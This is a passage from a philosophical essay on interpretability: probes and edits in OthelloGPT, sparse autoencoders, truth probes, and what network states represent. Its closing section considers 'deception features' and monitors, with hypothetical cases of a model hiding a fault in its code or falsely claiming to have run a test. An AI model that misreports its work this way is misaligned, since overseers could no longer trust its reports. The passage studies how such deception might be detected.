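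In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-type language model to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a sequence of tokens, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

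To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorising whole sequences can't explain its success.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. On a network with random weights, the error rate of the same kind of nonlinear probe was always at least 25%.

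Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the board information that the probe decoded. They chose a square, changed the activations until the probe's output for that square was a different colour, and let the network finish its computation. Then they compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on a board with that square changed. If eight moves were legal, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted each illegal prediction and each missing legal move as an error, so a network that got seven of the eight right would have two errors.

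They did this for 1,000 boards that could occur in a game and 1,000 that could not. The edit reduced the average number of prediction errors, measured against the edited boards, from 2.68 to 0.12 for the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the impossible ones. The impossible boards are especially good evidence, because no game in the training data could have contained them.

The nonlinear probe still left a doubt, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts as the worry that the probe computed the board and not the model. A revision by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it. They found that the network distinguishes the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), not black from white. Their results for the best layer were:

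| What the probe predicts | Kind of probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at each turn gives 61.8% accuracy. The linear probe for colour failed because a disc's colour depends on both who owns it and whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. No weighted sum can solve this kind of problem, just as none can detect food that is present when exactly one of two cells is active.

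The simpler probe also allowed a simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They removed a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

But the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe got the whole board right with the earliest layer at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe got the board right, and this happened more often as the board filled up. The researchers suggest that the network also has shortcuts for the end of the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are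 legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network uses information about the board late in the game, but perhaps not exclusively.

Later work has mostly supported the revised result. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on variants of the game, including some networks that had to handle more than one set of rules, and linear probes could still find "mine", "yours" and "empty". The end-game results suggest that the usual account of OthelloGPT is too simple. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises that account as a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

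*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network. To interpret this result, we need to know how much of the board can be predicted without tracking flips. Suppose there are 40 discs on the board, and 10 of them no longer belong to the player who placed them. Someone who ignored every flip would still be right about the 24 empty squares and the other 30 discs, which is 54 squares out of 64, or 84%. A probe score of 84% would therefore be no evidence that the network tracks flips.

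*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retests the original claim against this kind of baseline. The baseline predictor receives facts such as which squares players have used, who played there and how long ago, but it never applies the rule for flipping discs. Only the probe's performance above that baseline counts as evidence that the network computes the flips. The claim is strongest for "mine" and "yours", as Nanda and colleagues' results would suggest.

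The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for a broader view, that language models build models of the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the interventions show that the network acquired information about the board and uses it in prediction, but don't show that it could discover new rules. This seems right, since every experiment edited a board that the network had already learned to track in training.

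### When a mapping can fit anything

The worry about nonlinear probes also applies to swapping. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers must first specify which activations correspond to each step. They then swap those activations between inputs and check how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If it always does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

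Researchers usually allow only linear mappings when they search for the right activations, but the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, researchers can map any network perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

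Roughly, the assumptions allow the mapping itself to perform the algorithm's computation. Because every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input and calculate what the algorithm would do at that step. After the swap, it can produce whatever activations make the later layers give the required answer. Similarly, a large enough codebook could translate the sound of rain into a geometry proof, even though the rain contains no geometry.

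Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With nonlinear mappings, they reached 100% accuracy in swaps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. This suggests that the simplicity of a successful mapping is better evidence than its success.

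Restricting the search to linear mappings avoids the problem but could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that repeat sequences of symbols using clearly nonlinear codes. It notes that nobody had yet found such a code playing a causal role in a large pretrained language model. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for such models, but it could be wrong.

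The Othello edits are fairly strong evidence here. They add one direction, which is about as simple as an intervention can be, so there is very little room for the mapping to compute the board itself.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Probes find only properties that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without such guidance. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions and is trained to closely rebuild a layer's activations by adding multiples of only a few of them at a time. For example, it could rebuild the activations (4, 3) as 5 times the direction (0.8, 0.6). Each learned direction is a candidate feature.

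To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. They can also ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common, and check how well the description predicts where else the feature will be active. The result of this check is the feature's automatic interpretability score.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic steered the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet using a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence what the model says about the bridge. But no ordinary text would activate the feature so strongly, so we can't infer from the experiment how much the model relies on the feature when someone asks for directions in San Francisco. Ewert's experiments with currents in the toad's tectum had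 a similar limitation.

Researchers have since run several tests of whether autoencoder features reflect what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of language models with random weights. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well.

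An untrained network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever the word "Monday" appears. The feature would be easy to describe, but the network wouldn't have learned anything about Mondays. Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely compare features from trained networks with those from random ones and measure how abstract the features are.

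Other measures distinguish trained from random networks better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders trained on a trained network did much better than those trained on a random one on most measures that use labelled data. The random network's features did better on one measure, which checks whether removing features affects only a chosen probe. Probes applied directly to the networks' activations scored 94% for the trained network and 84% for the random one, so much of the information the probes used was present without training the network.

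*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the network. It compares normal autoencoders with ones in which some weights stay at or near their random starting values. If learning the features matters, the normal autoencoders should do clearly better. They were significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30 comparisons. But they were significantly better for reading a property from a single feature with a probe in only 21 of 30 comparisons, and for editing the network's behaviour in only 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a difference that wasn't significant could still be real. Even so, the results suggest an autoencoder can do fairly well on these tests without learning all of its features from the network.

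In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that read autoencoder features with ordinary probes trained directly on the activations. The autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage, including when data were scarce or labels were unreliable. These features may still help researchers notice properties they hadn't thought to look for. But researchers need to test whether an interpretable feature carries the relevant information and whether the network uses it, just as they would for any other direction.

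### Words that a model might say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tests whether models much larger than the Othello network use their internal states. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for states that a model could put into words, even if it never did.

To find a direction in a language model's activations for each word in its vocabulary, researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to separate a general tendency to say the word from the needs of one context. They call the result the Jacobian lens. By comparing the current activations with these directions, they can list the words the model is most disposed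 to say.

For example, the researchers gave the model a sentence beginning "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the activations along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked best at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

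Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different tasks use the same direction. If they do, swapping "France" for "China" inside the model should make it answer questions about the country's capital, language and continent as if they were about China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101 (53%). The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active along its direction.

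In another experiment, most of the information that probes picked up made little difference to the network's answers. The researchers made a separate probe for each intermediate concept and split its direction into two parts. The part they could build from the word directions accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the other part did so in only 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the word directions from changing.

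Whether the model used a direction also depended on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal "Spanish" direction with "French" while it processed the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was about equally active in all these cases.

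The experiment shows that the model didn't rely on this particular state to continue in Spanish. It must have used some other information about the language, since the passage was still in Spanish and other activations could have carried that information. This supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that doing so makes claims about representation less general. That is a drawback, but a general claim that the model uses its "Spanish" direction would have hidden the difference between naming the language and writing in it.

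Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to a global workspace, a theory of how the human brain makes some information widely available for reasoning and speech. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. Their evidence about how the models use these states doesn't depend on the comparison, but it is limited to concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary, because the lens covers only those. The lens also selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so we would expect changing them to affect the model's output. The effects on unstated steps, such as the spider, are more informative.

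### What each method establishes

| Method | What a positive result supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what excites a unit | Information about that property | The unit also responds to things nobody tested |
| Training a probe | Information about the property | The probe computes the property or memorises the labels |
| Removing a property | Use in the task tested | The removal damaged other information |
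| Steering | The direction can affect the output | The activation is one that no normal input produces |
| Swapping activations | Use, if the output changes as predicted | The mapping is flexible enough to fit any algorithm |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | A candidate feature to test for information and use | The feature reflects the input and not what the network learned |

The best evidence combines several of these methods. In the network trained on Othello, a simple probe reads the state of the board from the activations. A simple edit to the activations changes the board they encode, and the network then predicts moves that would be legal on the new board. There is strong evidence that the curve units carry information about curves, but less evidence that the network uses it. For most autoencoder features, there is less evidence of either. AN2 would also do well by these standards,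 but philosophers who accept the evidence about it still disagree about whether it represents a bat.

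## Do states inside artificial networks represent anything?

In the network that learned Othello, some activations carry information about the board, and the network uses that information to predict moves. According to teleosemantics, a state represents something only if it also has a function that it can fail to perform. If AN2 has such a function, it comes from natural selection. An artificial network has no ancestors, so its states could only get functions from its designers or from training.

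### Does training give states functions?

To train a network, researchers start with random weights, run an example through it and measure how far its output is from the right one. They then calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and move every weight a little in the better direction. They repeat this for a huge number of examples.

Suppose a language model is learning whether to continue a sentence with "are" or "is". One of its units is active in 80 of 100 sentences with a plural subject, but in only 20 of 100 with a singular one. Training strengthens the unit's link to "are" by one step each time the unit is active before "are", and weakens that link by one step each time the unit is active before "is". After 200 sentences, the link is 60 steps stronger. A unit active in 50 sentences of each kind would end with its link unchanged. Real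 steps vary in size, but the principle is the same.

The unit comes to promote "are" because its activity correlated with plural subjects. Dretske called this recruitment. It is more like a rat learning to press a lever than like evolution, because training changes a single network rather than a population. Dretske's reason for excluding innate responses therefore doesn't apply to a network's states, so the case for explanatory content is stronger for them than for AN2. Ludwig's objection still applies, since the link between the unit and "are" forms before the unit has any function.

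In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to large language models. The final version (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions, but they don't claim that the models understand anything or are conscious.

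In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a reader objects that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple feedback controller until it succeeds. Dretske would accept that those states represent something, as he did for the thermostat. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to deny that a function acquired in training is enough for representation.

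Not every state in a trained network has a function. A heart's thumping is a side effect of its pumping, and training may likewise produce some states only as side effects. Others don't come from training at all. Heap and colleagues found easily described features even in language models with random weights, and a feature that existed before training can't have arisen because it helped the network. If removing a state makes the output worse, that shows the network uses the state now, but not that training kept it for the information it carries.

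This problem is easier to solve for networks than for crickets, because researchers can retrain a network under different conditions, whereas biologists have to look for islands without bats. For example, researchers could invent a version of Othello in which the owner of a disc never affects which moves are legal. If a network trained on that game still distinguished "mine" from "yours" just as clearly, the distinction would probably be a by-product. If the distinction were weaker or absent, that would be good evidence that the original network makes it because it helps to predict moves.

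Yuan and Søgaard (2025) provide weaker evidence of the same kind. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. This makes it unlikely that the features are an accident of one network. But they could still be a by-product that the networks share, like the thumping sound that all hearts make.

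### From the next word to the world

Even if a state inside a language model has a function, that function may concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it might perform by doing so, such as describing the world accurately.

A state that helps a language model predict text may not match the facts the text is about. Suppose that 80% of the sentences about bats' eyesight in a model's training text call them blind, though bats can see. Training then rewards the model for giving "blind" a probability of about 80% in such sentences. The state responsible for this prediction is false if it represents what bats are like but true if it represents what people write about them, and training does not push the model to change it.

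A model's training may select states that correlate with facts, but it selects them because they help predict text, just as Sober's toy selects green balls because they are small. People often write what is true, so the same states often do both. But the training error still depends on what people write, which suggests that text prediction alone gives most states functions concerning text.

Board games may be an exception. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that a model trained to predict moves can acquire states whose function is to track the board, because tracking the board is a good way to predict moves. In Othello, however, the sequence of moves completely determines the position, so a record of a legal game cannot be wrong about which discs are on the board. We can therefore learn little from this example about subjects that text can get wrong, such as bats.

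Another suggestion is that a model's states are about things in the world because the relations among the states match the relations among the things. *Representation in large language models*, by Cameron Yetman, describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) that tests this for colours. They gave a GPT model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers shuffled the pairs at random. When they instead rotated the colours, so that each code went with a different name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%.

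Memorised pairs can't easily explain this result, so the model had probably learned how colours relate to one another. But it did just as well when the names were paired with the wrong codes. So the pattern of relations can't be what ties the word "red" to red rather than to another colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a structural match isn't enough by itself.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the connection between a language model's states and the world comes partly from the people who wrote its training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read what others say. They think a language model can be connected to uranium in the same way. *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on the blog of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, objects that indirect grounding through other people's words can't replace direct grounding.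 A person who reads about uranium has already seen metal and felt heat. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on other people's contact with the world, but they don't think this prevents its states from being about uranium.

Their main argument for functions concerning the world is based on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question, partly by whether they are true. Researchers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If a state survives this training because it helps the chatbot give true answers, it has a function that depends on how the world is.

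The difficulty about bats returns here in a milder form. Suppose that people prefer the true answer in 90 of 100 comparisons and a plausible falsehood in the other 10. Fine-tuning pushes the chatbot towards the answer they prefer in all 100. One could conclude that it selects for approval and not for truth. But in most of the 90, people approved of the answer because they had checked it, so its truth is part of the reason for the reward:

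true answer → approval → reward → changed weights

As with the frog, the history contains both properties, and a theory of content needs a way to choose between them. Most of the chatbot's language learning also happened before fine-tuning, and a state that fine-tuning left unchanged doesn't gain a new function just because it persisted.

Robots avoid some of these problems. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language and records of action. If training keeps a state because it helps a robot's hand close on a cup, success depends on the cup itself rather than on what people write about cups. This makes the case for content about the world stronger than it is for a chatbot. Chen, Yuan and colleagues found in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?* that training on pictures of the board as well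 as moves improved a network's play and made its internal states more robust. But adding images alone doesn't strengthen the case in the same way, because a network can learn patterns in pixels without having the function of tracking what the pixels depict.

Cojocariu (2026) rejects the whole approach in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holding that grounding is something organisms achieve and that adding functions and selection to the account only produces another concept of grounding. But to exclude networks, a defender of this view has to identify something besides information and function that organisms have and that matters to representation. The flexibility the received view requires is one candidate, but a machine could have that too.

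### When a feature fires without its object

Harding requires that a network's activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property in question. She wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman drops this requirement. His conditions are that a state carries information about something, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state plays a causal role in the behaviour.

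He gives two reasons, both involving a map of Toronto. Accuracy doesn't guarantee success, because someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Inaccuracy doesn't guarantee failure either, because someone who drives only on highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways.

This is a good argument against inferring a state's accuracy directly from the system's performance, but it doesn't show that a state could represent without being able to misrepresent. Both examples depend on the fact that we can tell which parts of the map are wrong regardless of how the driver uses it. If nothing could count as a mistake in the map, we would have no reason to call it inaccurate in the second example.

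Interpreters need a standard of error to decide what a feature represents. Suppose researchers label a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" because 900 of the 1,000 passages that activate it most are about that bridge. The other 100 are about a similar red bridge in Lisbon. Either the feature misrepresents the Lisbon bridge as the Golden Gate 100 times, or it represents red suspension bridges and is correct all 1,000 times. This is the disjunction problem again, and more examples won't solve it, because the researchers can always widen the label to cover them.

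Looking at what the network does next would help to choose between the two labels. Suppose the feature makes the network predict words about San Francisco in the passages about Lisbon, and its predictions get worse. The narrower label then explains a failure that the wider one doesn't. If the feature only promotes words that suit both bridges, such as "cable" and "span", the wider label is better because there is no failure to explain.

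Sometimes neither label will be right. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's contents may be partly or wholly alien, because its training rewards distinctions people have no use for. What looks like a mistake might then be a correct response to something we have no word for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that sparse autoencoders produce finer or coarser features depending on the researchers' settings. One setting might produce a single feature for both bridges, while another might produce a separate feature for each. They doubt there has to be one correct way to divide up a network, so whether a feature made a mistake may depend partly on which division the researchers are using.

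### The apple and the iPod

OpenAI researchers reported in 2021 that the image model CLIP misclassified an apple as an iPod when they stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on it. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures which captions belong with which pictures. To classify a picture, researchers give CLIP a list of possible descriptions and take the one it matches most closely to the picture.

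The classification was plainly wrong, but it is less clear that any state inside CLIP was false. Suppose 1,000 pictures in its training data showed the word "iPod", and 950 of them had captions mentioning an iPod because the pictures showed the device, its box or an advertisement. A state that responded to the written word would have helped CLIP match those pictures with their captions. The state was false of the apple if it means "there is an iPod here", but it may well have been true if it means "the caption will probably mention an iPod", since someone who posted a picture of an apple labelled "iPod" would probably mention the label.

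The training favours the second reading, because it rewarded CLIP for matching images with captions, not for recognising objects. The researchers then used caption matches to identify objects, which is a different task. On this reading, the failure resembles that of magnetic bacteria in the wrong hemisphere, since a state that guided the system well in one setting misled it in another. Whether the state itself was false depends on how distal we take its content to be.

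Researchers could decide between the readings by checking whether later layers treat the device and the word differently. If CLIP combined the "iPod" state with another state that distinguished writing from objects, the "iPod" state would probably concern the subject of the picture. If nothing in the network made this distinction, the label would have triggered the state much as a recorded song from a loudspeaker triggers a cricket's response.

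### Truth and negation

Researchers have also looked for states that represent whether a statement is true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this idea on LLaMA 30B. As Yetman reports, they trained probes on six sets of true and false statements, and the probes classified between 72.2% and 97.3% of the statements correctly. Accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes did badly even after training on all the original statements together with other negated ones.

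A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance. Suppose a probe had learned to detect whether the words of a statement usually appear together. It would correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Rome is the capital of France" false. But it would also label "Paris is not the capital of France" true, because "Paris" and "France" still appear together. If it were right about 90% of the original statements, it would be right about only 10% of their negations. A probe that tracked nothing relevant would score about 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly more general ones.

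Yetman replies that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if indirectly. He compares this with the early visual cortex, where cells respond directly to patterns on the retina but the brain uses them to detect objects. He is right that the activations carry information, but the comparison is less convincing as an argument that they represent truth. The link these probes relied on failed when someone added the word "not", whereas the link between retinal patterns and objects holds in most situations where an animal uses its eyes.

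Later work tried to meet the objections. According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark (2024) built new sets of statements to address the problem of generalisation, and changed the activations to test whether the states they had found affect the model's output. This makes it more plausible that a model has and uses states that track truth. But a state could pass both tests by tracking what people generally accept rather than what is true. To tell which of these a state tracks, researchers need statements that are widely believed but false, such as "Bats are blind".

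Calling such a state a belief requires still more. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The probes on negated statements illustrate why coherence matters. A probe that gives a probability of 0.9 to both "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation is incoherent, because exactly one of the two is true and their probabilities should sum to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the more fully a state meets the criteria, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

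### Would these states satisfy the received view?

Some features in networks are much less tied to one stimulus than AN2 is. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks", which described the labelled apple, also reports a unit in CLIP that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. These inputs have almost nothing in common as patterns of pixels. This unit meets Sterelny's demand for several cues far better than an ant's response to the smell of a corpse does.

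Perceptual constancy separates a thing from the way it happens to stimulate the senses. A unit that responds alike to a man in a costume and to his written name doesn't show this constancy, because it has not, by itself, separated the man from the name. Its broad response makes it look like a concept, but may also have made CLIP easy to fool with a label. A person who reads "iPod" on an apple also thinks of an iPod, but still sees that the object is an apple.

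Other features have more flexible effects. The "France" state that Gurnee and colleagues swapped for "China" contributes to different outputs depending on the question, which comes close to what Sterelny and Ward ask for. However, such swaps often failed. Curve units in image models, by contrast, respond to a narrow property but feed into the recognition of many kinds of object, much as retinal ganglion cells do in an animal.

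So a defender of the received view has no general reason to exclude networks. Someone who requires flexibility could accept that the "France" state in a language model represents France and deny that AN2 represents a bat. Burge's argument that content adds nothing is harder to apply to networks. It is stronger in one way, because researchers can write down every arithmetic step from a network's input to its output, which nobody can do for a cricket. But that list would contain billions of steps, while the hypothesis that a state represents France is one sentence long and predicts how the answers to many questions should change when researchers alter that state. Richmond could accept this benefit and still treat content as a useful way of modelling the network.

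### What an interpreter may claim

The table lists what a researcher may reasonably claim about a network's state and a property X, given different kinds of evidence. Its liberal column follows teleosemantics. Under Yetman's conditions, researchers could say "represents" earlier, once they had shown that the network uses the state in robust behaviour.

| Evidence | Claim on liberal standards | Claim on received standards |
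|---|---|---|
| Correlation only | The state carries information about X | The state carries information about X |
| Correlation and causal use | The network uses this information in the task tested, and the state may represent X | The state is a detector that helps to cause the output |
| Correlation, causal use, a function from training and a test for error | The state represents X, and was false on the inputs where it occurred without X | The detector has a function and sometimes fails at it. It represents X only if it also responds to X in varied forms and contributes to varied tasks |

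A claim to have found a "truth feature" usually belongs in one of the first two rows. A probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones justifies the first row, but only for the kinds of statement tested. Interventions like those of Marks and Tegmark support the second. To justify the third, researchers would have to show that training favoured the state because it tracks truth rather than what people write or approve of, and they would have to find inputs on which the two differ.

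"Deception feature" is a more ambitious label. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying as asserting something one doesn't believe. On these definitions, a model can't deceive without something like an intention, or lie without something like a belief. They also point out that "feature" can mean either the internal state or the property it responds to. A researcher who finds a state that is active during deception has found a vehicle, but its content might be any of several things:

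| What the model is doing | "This text is about deception" | "This statement is false" | "I am misleading the user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately summarising a novel about a con man | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Making an honest mistake about a date | Silent | Silent or active | Silent |
| Writing a false line for a character in a farce about mistaken identity | Silent or active | Active | Silent |
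| Giving a true answer chosen to hide a fault in its code | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Falsely reporting that it has run a test, to avoid a complaint | Silent | Active | Active |

Distinguishing the last two contents requires examples other than ordinary lies and honest answers, such as the true but misleading answer or the line in the farce. If the state is also supposed to cause the deception, suppressing it should stop the model from misleading people without making it worse at summarising novels about con men.

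A company that only wants a warning doesn't need to settle what the state represents. If the state reliably accompanies deceptive answers in the conditions where people use the model, it can trigger a human check, just as smoke can trigger an alarm without representing fire. That reliability still needs testing on new kinds of input, as the negated statements showed. But even a reliable warning doesn't show that the model knew its answer was false and meant to mislead. To claim that, the company also needs evidence of a belief and an intention.
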